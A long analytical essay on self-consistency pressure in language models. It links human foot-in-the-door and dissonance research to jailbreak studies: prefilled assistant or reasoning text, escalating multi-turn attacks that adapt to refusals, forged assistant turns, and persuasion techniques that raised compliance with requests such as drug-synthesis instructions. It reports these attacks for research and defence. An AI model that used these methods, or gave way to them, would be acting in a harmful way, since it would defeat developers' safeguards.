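# Self-consistency pressure as a way to manipulate reasoning models

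## Foot-in-the-door in people, and how a model continues its own text

Self-consistency pressure is a language model's tendency to continue in line with what its context shows it has already said, reasoned or done. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. Its context is all the text available to it at that moment: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and whatever the model itself has written so far. The tendency is usually useful, because an assistant that contradicts itself is less helpful. But someone can also exploit it to get a model to do what it would ordinarily refuse, either by getting the model to agree to something small first or by writing words of agreement into the context as though the model had produced them.

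Reasoning models make the matter more pressing. Developers train these models to write out a chain of thought, a passage of working that can run to thousands of words, before the final answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. A chain of thought gives the answer a great deal of extra text to agree with, and somebody who manages to put words into it may steer everything that follows. It also gives the model room to correct a bad start before the answer begins, so it is not obvious in advance whether reasoning makes the pressure worse or better. (Self-consistency pressure has nothing to do with the method of the same name, in which a program samples several answers to one question and keeps the commonest.)

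Human beings show something similar, and psychologists have studied it for sixty years.

### Freedman and Fraser's two experiments

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, psychologists at Stanford University, published two field experiments under the title *Compliance Without Pressure*. Both took place in Palo Alto, California, and ended with a request that most people would turn down.

In the first experiment, a caller telephoned housewives and asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours and go through the cupboards, listing every household product. Of 36 women who had received no earlier call, 22.2% agreed. Another 36 had answered eight questions about the soaps they used in a call three days earlier, and 52.8% of them agreed to the visit. There were two other groups of 36. Women who had agreed to answer the soap questions but were never asked them accepted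 the visit 33.3% of the time. Women who had only heard a description of the caller's organization accepted 27.8% of the time. Familiarity with the caller therefore explains little of the increase. It is hard to tell whether agreeing to answer questions has any effect on its own, since only four more women accepted the visit in that group than in the group with no earlier call (12 versus 8).

The second experiment varied how closely the small request resembled the large one. An experimenter went to people's homes and asked them to display a small sign or sign a petition, for either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later a different person, apparently from a different organization, asked to put up a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn and showed them a photograph of the badly lettered sign hiding much of the front of a house. Only 16.7% of people with no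 earlier visit agreed, compared with 76.0% of those who had taken the small safe-driving sign. In each of the other three groups, between 47% and 48% agreed. One of those groups had signed the petition about California's beauty, which shared neither the cause nor the task with the large sign.

The surprising result in that last group suggested to Freedman and Fraser that the first agreement had changed something more general than people's opinions about road safety, and that people may have come to see themselves as the sort who say yes to strangers with a good cause.

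Later work found a much smaller effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), put it at r = .17 even under the best conditions. That is a gap of about 17 percentage points when half of all people comply, compared with the gaps of 31 and 59 points that Freedman and Fraser found. The pooled effect also required a prosocial request, meaning one that serves a good cause. It depended on whether an incentive came with the first request, but not on how long the experimenter waited before making the second.

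A newer and larger synthesis, Ferguson (2024), found a slightly bigger effect with the same restriction. It pooled 217 effect sizes from studies with 31,242 participants, all on how one moral act influences the next. Good behavior reliably led to more good behavior only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% interval 0.29 to 0.59), or a correlation of roughly .21. In studies where the second act was a bad one, a good deed made people somewhat more willing to misbehave afterwards, an effect called moral licensing, by 0.25 standard deviations.

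The direct replications are even less encouraging. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. It worked in Ukraine but not in Poland the first time, and had no significant effect in either country the second time. According to the same paper, nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original.

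The foot-in-the-door effect in people is real on average but modest, and it is tied to good causes, whereas AI developers worry about harmful requests. The human literature gives no strong reason to expect that a series of small favors will lead a person to do harm. Moral licensing is a different mechanism, because the later act departs from the earlier one instead of continuing it. If complying with small, harmless requests does make language models more likely to comply with harmful ones, that needs its own evidence and probably its own explanation.

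### Two accounts of the effect in people

Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem put forward in 1967, is the account closest to Freedman and Fraser's own guess. Bem proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. When their inner sense of an attitude is weak or ambiguous, they have to infer it from their behavior, as an outside observer would. A woman who has just spent five minutes answering questions about soap can conclude, without noticing, that she must be someone who helps with surveys. When the larger request comes, she acts on that conclusion.

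*A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1957) treats a person's knowledge, opinions and awareness of their own acts as separate elements, any two of which may be consonant, dissonant or irrelevant to one another. Two elements x and y are dissonant if, taking them alone, not-x follows from y. Dissonance is unpleasant, and Festinger compared it to hunger because it drives a person to act until it is gone. Its strength depends on the proportion of relevant elements that clash, weighted by their importance. People can reduce it by changing what they do, by changing the situation, or by adding new elements that fit, as when a smoker looks for articles critical of the research on smoking. They also avoid situations that would increase it. In the lawn sign example, the thought "I support safe driving and did something about it" would clash with "I have just refused to help safe driving",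 and saying yes avoids the clash.

Both accounts fit the two experiments, but later research raised problems for both. If self-perception theory is right, a more demanding first request should have a bigger effect, because a demanding act is better evidence of an attitude. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no such relation and judged the theory seriously flawed. The finding about incentives fits the theory better, since a favor done for a reward reveals little about the person who did it. Dolinski (2009) raised the simpler objection that people grant and refuse several requests every day, so it is odd that one more trivial agreement should change how they see themselves.

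Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, argued that attitude measurements cannot decide between the two theories. In the tests he examined, people acted against their own opinion, and some were first reminded what that opinion was. Dissonance theory was supposed to predict more attitude change after a reminder, because the conflict would be more vivid. Self-perception theory was supposed to predict less, because people with a clear sense of their attitude have little need to infer it from their behavior. Greenwald then derived the opposite prediction from each theory. A vivid opinion may be one the person is committed to, and commitment makes it resist change, so dissonance theory can equally well predict less change. To show that self-perception theory can equally well predict more, Greenwald gave the example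 of a priest, long known as an opponent of legal abortion, who carries a placard in favor of it at a demonstration. An observer would infer a stronger change of heart in the priest than in an ordinary demonstrator. When a result contradicts either theory, its supporters can always blame the procedure. Greenwald made an exception for physiological and other non-cognitive measurements, which might detect discomfort directly.

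Explaining a language model's behavior by a desire to be consistent has the same problem. Such an explanation needs predictions that could turn out to be false, and we can derive some from how a model produces text.

### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the whole sequence so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

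P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. An unlucky early choice therefore stays in the sequence, and the rest of the answer has to continue from it.

Given the same tokens in the same order, an ordinary language model computes the same probabilities for the next token (apart from small numerical differences), no matter who wrote the text. It keeps no separate record of which tokens it wrote. The software stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text. If an outsider copied a model's own words exactly and put them where the model would have written them, no experiment on the model's output could detect a difference. A person can remember making a promise and can deny a forged one, but a model can distinguish its own text from a forgery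 only by traces in the text itself.

Role tags are the most obvious trace. A chat model receives its text as one long sequence, which markers divide into sections from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, any tools such as a search engine, and the assistant, which is the model itself. In a reasoning model, another pair of markers separates the chain of thought from the final answer that follows it in the assistant's section. Developers train the model to treat these sections differently. It learns to follow the system's instructions, answer the user, and treat tool output as information rather than instructions. In training, the assistant's section nearly always contains the assistant's own work, and this is even more true of the chain of thought, so the model gets little practice in treating its own reasoning as something someone else might have written.

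Style is a second trace of whether the model wrote a text. On-policy text is text the model generated, and off-policy text comes from another model or a person. On-policy text consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave a high probability, because sampling favors them. Off-policy text, even when fluent and correct, tends to include words the model would seldom have picked. The model's probabilities therefore contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but whether a model uses it has to be tested experimentally.

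A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's answer or reasoning, and which the model then continues. Programmers may use one harmlessly, for instance by opening the answer with a bracket so that the model produces structured data instead of a chatty introduction. Normally the model itself writes the first few tokens after the assistant's marker, and refusals usually begin there. With a prefill, those tokens are already in place, so the model is continuing an answer already under way rather than responding to a claim it could dispute. A prefill in the reasoning block acts earlier but leaves the model more room to change course, both in the rest of its reasoning and in the answer.

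Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can write any part of the sequence it continues. Developers who use a model over the internet typically send the entire conversation with each request, so they can sometimes write the assistant's earlier turns too. Some services remove the reasoning from earlier turns before the next turn begins, so that reasoning can't create pressure to stay consistent with it later.

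### Consistency without a motive: an invented example

The following numbers are made up, and serve only to show how far prediction alone can go. A user has asked an assistant for something harmful. Suppose that two kinds of writer might be producing the assistant's side of the conversation, one that complies with such requests and one that refuses them, and that before any answer appears the chance of a complying writer is 2%. Now the answer opens with a phrase of agreement. A complying writer would open that way half the time (probability 0.5), a refusing writer one time in a thousand (0.001). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

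P(complying | opening) = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.01 / 0.01098 ≈ 0.91

One short phrase raises the probability that the writer is complying from 2% to about 91%. The odds of compliance start at 1 to 49, and a complying writer is 500 times as likely to use the phrase as one who isn't complying, so the odds rise to about 10 to 1. The most probable continuation is now whatever a complying writer would most probably write. The calculation doesn't involve any desire to be consistent or discomfort about changing course.

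A vaguer opening, one that a refusing writer would use one time in ten, raises the chance of a complying writer only to about 9%. The original phrase also has less effect if it appears more often in refusals. Suppose that one refusing answer in twenty contains such an opening, either because outsiders sometimes insert it or because training has included answers that start to comply and then stop. The probability of the phrase in a refusal is then 0.05 instead of 0.001, and the chance of a complying writer falls from 91% to 17%. Much of the effect therefore depends on how often a refusal follows a compliant beginning, and training can in principle raise that frequency.

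A system that predicts text well has to behave roughly as if it had done this sum, because in ordinary writing people who begin to agree mostly go on to agree. But real models do not carry out the sum step by step, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant changes its probabilities in ways that no two-writer picture captures.

The way a model continues its own text closely resembles the process in Bem's theory. In both cases, an act serves as evidence about whoever performed it, and the next act follows from the conclusion drawn. Nothing in the model's arithmetic corresponds to the discomfort Festinger described.

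### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Three explanations could account for self-consistency pressure in a model.

The context explanation, which the example illustrates, is that earlier text shifts what comes next, whoever wrote it. The authorship explanation is that earlier text shifts the model more when it appears to be the model's own. Appearance matters here because the only evidence of who wrote the text is in the text itself. The commitment explanation is that the model holds to an earlier position as people do, and more firmly when it seems to have chosen that position freely.

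They come apart when an experimenter keeps the content of the earlier text fixed and varies one other thing.

| What changes | Context | Authorship | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: the same words, tagged as the model's or as someone else's | No difference | Stronger pull when tagged as the model's | Stronger pull when tagged as the model's |
| Style: the same content, in the model's manner or in another | No difference, if both versions point equally clearly to the same continuation | Stronger pull in the model's manner | Stronger pull, so far as the style makes the position look like the model's own |
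| Choice: the same act, done freely or on instruction | No difference | No difference | Stronger pull when done freely |

More than one of these may be true, and they probably contribute to different degrees. A model might follow any text in its context to some extent, and text under its own tag a little more.

Clean tests are also harder to build than the table suggests. Moving a sentence from the user's message into the assistant's answer changes both its apparent author and its position. The sentence now comes immediately before the words the model has to produce, perhaps in the middle of a paragraph that the model must finish just to stay grammatical. Either change could explain a difference between the two placements. A better comparison keeps the words in place and changes only the label naming their author, or puts another assistant's answer and the model's own in the same position.

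Choice is harder still to isolate. To tell a model that it is free to decide, the experimenter has to add words to the context, and those words may change the output by themselves, so the design needs a control in which the same offer of choice precedes an irrelevant task. A clean effect of choice would favor the commitment explanation over the other two, since neither predicts it, but it would not establish that anything in the model resembles Festinger's drive. Greenwald's difficulty would remain, because a free act is better evidence about the actor than an act under orders, and even an observer with no stake in the matter would draw a stronger conclusion from it. However, an experimenter can read a model's probabilities and internal activity directly, which no one could do with a person in 1975, and these may provide evidence that answers alone do not.

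Even in people, it is uncertain whether freely choosing to argue against one's own view makes attitudes shift more. In *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024), 4,898 people in 39 laboratories wrote essays. Arguing against one's own view shifted attitudes, but having a free choice about writing the essay made no significant difference.

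## Small requests before large ones in conversations with chatbots

Freedman and Fraser's procedure is easy to copy on a chatbot by making the large request something the model usually refuses. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Call Me A Jerk*, which tested seven persuasion techniques. They held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024 that does not write out a chain of thought. Each conversation ended with a request either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic.

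In the commitment condition, the user first asked for a milder insult or for the synthesis of a harmless flavoring, and the model complied. This first exchange raised the share of conversations in which the model gave the harsher insult from 18.8% to 100%, and the share in which it gave the lidocaine instructions from 0.7% to 100%. Each percentage is based on 1,000 conversations. Both increases are several times the average effect in people.

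Other results in the same study make this look less like commitment. Each technique had its own control prompt, and compliance with the lidocaine request under those controls ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The highest rate came from the control for flattery, in which the user opened with an irrelevant remark and the model had agreed to nothing beforehand. Ordinary changes of wording were evidently enough to remove GPT-4o mini's refusal of this question. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the model either always complied without persuasion or never complied at all in 22 of 49 combinations of technique and request. In the rest, the seven techniques together raised compliance only from 23% to 33%.

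Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models in their published follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller models of three companies, and asked for instructions for making one of six regulated substances. They counted an answer as compliant if it gave at least part of the procedure. Across all seven techniques, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment, in which the model first explained how to make a related and easier substance, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%.

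The effect varied by model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), commitment raised compliance from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller increase is probably a ceiling effect. The three models contributed equally to the 47% average for direct requests, so Haiku 4.5 must have complied with roughly 82% of those, which left little room for an increase. Every conversation in the follow-up ran with reasoning switched on, so the results show that a chain of thought does not make a model immune, but not whether it helps the model resist.

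### What the commitment condition leaves open

In both studies, the commitment control is the request alone. The treatment puts a related question and a full answer before the request, with the answer under the model's own tag. All three explanations predict a rise in compliance. The researchers suggest that models learn from human text in which people follow through on what they have begun, which is close to the context explanation.

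The follow-up includes a test close to the missing control, apparently by accident. To test reciprocity, Meincke and colleagues had the user give the model synthesis instructions as a favor before making the request. In their published example, these instructions are for the same easier substance that the model explains in the commitment example. Compliance was 24% when the favor took little effort and 31% when it took more, both below the 47% baseline. When roughly the same material appeared in the model's turn instead, compliance was 83%.

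That favors the authorship explanation over the context explanation, but only weakly. The user's version included talk of a favor, which a model may treat as suspicious. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro say that newer models comply less when they detect a persuasion tactic. The user's version also lacked a question of this kind followed by an answer, the pattern a text predictor would continue. A proper test would put identical instructions in both places and leave out the favor.

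Free choice did not vary. Jordan notes that the researchers scripted the first compliance in the follow-up. Any position the model held to there was therefore one that someone else had written.

### Conversations that escalate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and many successful ones build up over several turns. *Foot In The Door* (2024) drew on Bem's self-perception theory to design such an attack. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) automated a similar idea in *Foot-In-The-Door*. Their program takes a model through a series of increasingly harmful requests and adjusts the series whenever the model refuses, so that the conversation before the last request contains no refusals.

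They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the seven is a reasoning model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge (here GPT-4o) finds that the attack obtained harmful help. It averaged 94% on JailbreakBench and 91% on HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests.

Such rates alone are weak evidence about the effect of consistency pressure. As *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out, one multi-turn attack may beat another because its requests are better written, because it has a better rule for when to retry, or because it tries more often. Weng and colleagues allowed three attempts at each harmful request and used 16 queries on average.

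Their further tests are more informative. In one, they kept only part of each conversation. The late exchanges, already close to the final request in harmfulness, accounted for most of the effect, while a few mild early exchanges followed by the final request had much less effect. In people, a trivial first request is supposed to be enough. The result fits the context explanation well, since the rest of the harmful content is a likely continuation of a conversation that already contains nearly all of it.

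They also copied whole conversations from one model into another. Conversations that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B obtained harmful help from Mistral 7B for 76% of the requests and from GPT-4o mini for 70%. The earlier answers were tagged as the receiving model's own, and it mostly continued from them. The attack therefore doesn't require a model to have written the earlier answers itself. The full attack had reached 96% and 95% on these two models, but it could also adapt to refusals, so the gap isn't evidence that the model's own style matters.

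Ha, Kim and colleagues, in *M2S*, rewrote multi-turn jailbreaks as single messages, so the model had no earlier agreement of its own to be consistent with. The rewritten attacks worked as well as the originals and often better, which shows that an attack can remain effective without any earlier compliance. Having written the earlier answers itself could still make a model more likely to comply, and the single-message format may have made the requests harder to recognize.

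Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, measured how much the earlier turns of a conversation contribute to an attack's success. They had GPT-5 write 1,500 five-turn scenarios and sent the last request to seven models, both at the end of the conversation and alone. For 1,000 requests about illegal activities, the earlier turns raised the attack success rate from 0.7% to 33.5% on GPT-4o mini, from 27.4% to 59.4% on GPT-4o, and from 28.9% to 43.9% on GPT-5, a reasoning model run at low effort. The rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.7% on Claude 3 Haiku and fell from 1.3% to 0.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Google's filters stopped some requests before Gemini wrote anything.

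The other 500 requests asked for offensive content. On these, the earlier turns lowered the rate of replies judged harmful from 73.8% to 66.0% for GPT-4o and from 78.8% to 68.2% for GPT-5 mini, but raised it by 6 to 10 percentage points for three other OpenAI models. These figures are hard to interpret because the judge was told to count a reply as harmful even if it only matched the requested format.

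Removing the earlier conversation removes both the user's questions and the model's answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo think the earlier turns give the final request a respectable pretext, but the user's turns alone could provide one. A test of whether the model's answers matter would have to keep the questions and change only the answers, or have the user quote the same answers as another assistant's work.

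### The door in the face

In people, refusing one request can make agreeing to the next more likely. This is the reverse of what might be expected in a model if having complied makes it more likely to comply again. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester makes a request large enough to be refused, then makes the smaller one they intended all along. Robert Cialdini, who also worked on both studies by Meincke and colleagues, described the technique with several co-authors in 1975. In their field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. A direct replication in 2021 also found the effect. The pooled effect is small, with r between about .07 and .15, and it depends on a good cause, no delay between requests, and a single continuing interaction. Psychologists still disagree about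 whether it comes from returning a concession, from guilt, or from the contrast between the two requests.

Jordan tried the technique in August 2026 on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the 60 test questions asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Each question also had a larger version, which told the model to rank every member of the class, declare the ranking objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagreed. Every conversation ended with the smaller question, worded the same way. It came alone, after the model's own reply to the larger version, or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. In a further run, it followed a large request on an unrelated topic. Two judge models from other companies scored each answer, and it counted as compliance only if both agreed.

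| Model | Asked directly (%) | After a harmless question (%) | After the larger version (%) | Change after an unrelated large request (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −30.5 |
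| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −11.8 |

Making a small request first made four of the five Anthropic models more likely to answer the larger one. It made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to answer, and made no significant difference to the other two models. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about equally often when asked directly, but on the same questions the small request made Opus 5 answer more often and Gemini 3.1 Pro less often. Capability does not explain the split, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but its answer rate rose less.

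On all nine models, the smaller question was more successful after a larger version of itself than after an unrelated large request. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points and was significant on seven models. The models usually declined the large request, and did so equally often in both cases, so the relation between the two requests must matter.

Jordan attributes this to how much the model's refusal covers. A model can decline to call a ranking objective and still give its opinion without contradicting itself, whereas declining to write harmful instructions also rules out a shorter version of them. Results on requests that each model had refused on public benchmarks fit this explanation. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and retreating from a larger version produced no significant gain on any model. Opus 5 lost 13.3 points, but with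 only 30 requests that could be chance. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests to explain the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time.

The rewriting result shows what these models will refuse, but it involved no earlier turn, so it cannot show that the scope of one refusal carries over to the next. In the opinion questions, AI coders classed the refusals of 53 of the 60 smaller questions, when asked alone, as objections that the model didn't know enough to say. It is not clear why that objection would apply to a smaller question asked alone but not to the same question asked after the larger one.

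Part of the gain on Opus 5 is also an ordinary foot-in-the-door effect. Only 57.5% of its replies to the larger version were strict refusals. Many of the others gave part or all of the ranking, and after those it answered the smaller question at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after a strict refusal. When only strict refusals are counted and the same questions are compared, the gain is still 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting. But that comparison selects conversations by what the model did in them, so it is weaker evidence than the original design provides.

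Chatbots often end a refusal by offering to do something else, which is about as close as their replies come to an explicit commitment. In a separate set of conversations with six models, requests covered by such an offer succeeded far more often, but the association disappeared once Jordan controlled for the type of request and whether the model had actually refused. The sample was only 52 cases, so this is only weak evidence against the commitment explanation.

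No condition varied who appeared to have written the refusal. The larger request always came from the user, and it could make the smaller one look modest regardless of what came between them. A refusal that gives reasons might also guide the next answer just as well if another assistant had written it. Jordan proposes planting the same refusal with and without an offer. This would test the effect of the offer, but testing the effect of authorship would require planting the same refusal under two different names.

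### Refusals that persist

An earlier refusal may also create consistency pressure to keep refusing. After an unrelated large request, which it nearly always declined, Haiku 4.5 answered the smaller question 0.3% of the time, down from 30.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 26.2% to 0.3%. But answering a harmless factual question first had almost the same effect on both models, so the refusal itself may have contributed nothing. The design lacks an unrelated harmless question, which would help to show whether the refusal mattered.

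The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. This is hard to explain if one agreement simply leads to another. GPT-5 mini fell from 46.0% to 11.5% after answering a factual question, while the same version of the model doubled its compliance in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues after explaining how to make a related substance. Resemblance between the requests plausibly matters more than agreement, since one set of synthesis instructions leads naturally to another, but a sober factual answer does not lead to a harsh opinion about a company. The context explanation predicts both results. With the benchmark requests, however, the harmless question made no difference or raised compliance slightly, so the drop does not occur with every kind of request.

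Studies that Jordan cites give further evidence that refusals persist. Singhania and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeeded in 6.6% of conversations that began with a refusal and 54.7% of those that didn't. Much of that gap could arise because models refuse the worst requests both at the start and later. When Wei and colleagues (2023) inserted made-up examples of refusals into the context, attacks succeeded less often. This is better evidence because the researchers controlled what the model saw. It also suggests that a refusal can have this effect even if the model didn't write it.

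In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had at first refused became substantially more likely to comply as a user persisted for up to eleven turns. Refusals kept declining even as the user's messages became less openly harmful, which points to something in the accumulated conversation as a cause. The paper suggests that partial concessions build on one another, but it does not claim that accumulated context is the only cause.

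*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that all these studies lack. It gave Gemini and Grok the same harmful answers, either as the assistant's earlier turns or as records retrieved by a tool, and then tested whether the bad behavior spread to new questions. When the final message was neutral, it spread in at most 4.8% of cases under either label. When the user told the model to continue the earlier pattern, the harmful answers had a strong effect on both models as assistant turns. As tool records, they still had a strong effect on Gemini but little on Grok. Presenting the answers as the assistant's own therefore mattered much more on Grok than on Gemini, and only when the user asked for consistency.

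## GPT-4o's opinions after writing an essay

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether free choice affects how much writing an essay shifts GPT-4o's opinions, an effect that only the commitment explanation predicts. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, told it to disregard the essay, and then asked what it thought of him. Its ratings moved toward the essay's position, and they moved further when the request had offered a choice of sides. The design comes from a classic experiment on people, but the result of that experiment has recently come into doubt.

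### The experiment in people

Psychologists call the procedure induced compliance: they get people to argue against their own opinion, then measure whether the opinion has shifted. In an early version from 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been fun. The students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. According to Festinger's theory, a small payment gives people little outside reason to say something untrue, so the statement clashes more sharply with their real opinion. Later researchers varied choice instead of payment, telling some participants that writing the essay was entirely up to them and instructing others to write it. Participants given a choice can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so their opinions should shift more.

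The evidence for this came mostly from very small studies. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred of them. Most averaged fewer than 25 people per group, and none averaged more than 70. Vaidis and colleagues based their multi-laboratory replication on a 1983 experiment in which 30 students, ten to a group, wrote about banning alcohol on campus. The 1983 effect was d = 2.40, whereas meta-analyses of the procedure had given 0.81 and 0.51. (Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and by convention 0.8 is large.)

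In the replication, most laboratories had students write an essay arguing for higher tuition fees. One group was simply told to write it. In another, the experimenter reminded each student that taking part was voluntary, waited for them to agree, and gave them a form to sign. A third group also had a choice but wrote about something neutral. As intended, students given a choice felt freer to decline the fees essay than those who weren't (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but the choice made no difference to their opinions. Support for higher fees averaged 2.60 with a choice and 2.66 without (d = −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.04). Writing the fees essay did have an effect, since students who wrote the neutral one averaged 2.14 (d = 0.26).

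Students who argued for higher fees also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote the neutral essay, whether or not they had a choice. But among those with a choice, the more uncomfortable students favored the increase less. If discomfort drove the change of opinion, they should have favored it more, though Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test this.

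Critics objected that 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so students under instruction may still have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues answered that psychologists had counted nine earlier studies as support for the theory, although the low-choice groups in those studies gave higher ratings. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found that students who felt freer shifted further toward their essay's position. That is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because a student who strongly opposes higher fees might both feel less free and be harder to persuade. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory.

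### The two studies of GPT-4o

Lehr and colleagues ran their studies in October and early November 2024 through the ChatGPT website, with its memory feature off. GPT-4o does not write out a chain of thought.

In the first study, which had 150 conversations, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays favorable to Putin of about 600 words, 50 unfavorable ones, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o it could choose either side, but that they already had several essays of one kind and needed the other. In the next message, they introduced an "unrelated task" and told GPT-4o to answer from its broad knowledge instead of the essay. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence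 another. Compared with the control, the favorable essay raised the ratings by d = 2.16 and the unfavorable one lowered them by d = 1.80.

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half of the requests offered GPT-4o a choice of essay, as before, while the other half insisted on a particular one.

| Comparison | Ordered to write (d) | Offered a choice (d) |
|---|---|---|
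| Favorable essay and control | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Unfavorable essay and control | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| Favorable and unfavorable essay | 3.23 | 4.18 |

The increase with choice was statistically significant for both kinds of essay. It was clearest after favorable essays, where ratings were higher with a choice than without one by d = 0.98. After unfavorable essays, the difference between the two conditions was only 0.25. Lehr and colleagues attribute this imbalance to a slight tendency for offering a choice to raise all ratings of Putin, which would hide part of the effect when the essay lowers them.

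About three quarters of the shift in GPT-4o's ratings appeared even when it had no choice about which essay to write. The gap between ratings after favorable and unfavorable essays was 1.76 times the overall spread of ratings without a choice and 2.32 times with one. Lehr and colleagues accept that context may explain the part that appeared without a choice, and they base their case for something more on the remaining quarter.

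### From choice to commitment

Lehr and colleagues argue that a favorable essay in the context makes further favorable text more likely, and that it should do so equally whoever chose the topic. If choice changes the result, context cannot be the whole explanation. Psychologists explain the role of choice in people by a self that takes responsibility for what it does. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of such a self. They add that this implies neither consciousness nor free will, and that the underlying mechanism may differ from the human one.

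Differences in essay quality seem to explain little of the effect of choice. GPT-4o might simply have written better essays when it had a choice, and better essays might have had more influence, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays. It rated how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find it. The researchers had wanted to ask about persuasiveness directly, but Claude would not rate favorable essays about Putin as persuasive. The ratings differed little between conditions, and adjusting for them reduced the estimated effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53.

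This makes it unlikely that overall quality is the explanation, but the essays could still differ in ways the ratings missed. Four ratings capture little of a 600-word essay, and clarity averaged nearly 7 out of 7 in every group. A more direct check would put the essays written when GPT-4o had a choice into conversations where the request was an order, and vice versa. Any remaining difference would have to come from the request.

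The argument still has a weak step, because the request is also part of the context, and even an observer with no stake treats a freely chosen act as better evidence of someone's views than an ordered one. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked people to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess the writers' real opinions. Readers inferred favorable views from a favorable essay even when they knew the writer had no choice of side, and inferred them more strongly when the writer had chosen. GPT-4o's ratings follow the same pattern, which a model could produce just by predicting what the writer of each essay would say next.

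The two requests also differed in wording as well as choice. The one that offered a choice explained that the researchers were short of a certain kind of essay, while the other was phrased as an order. The control essays partly address this problem, since they also followed either an offer or an order, and GPT-4o's ratings of Putin differed between the two by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. But the control offer didn't mention a shortage or opposing sides, so the controls don't test whether those details affected the ratings.

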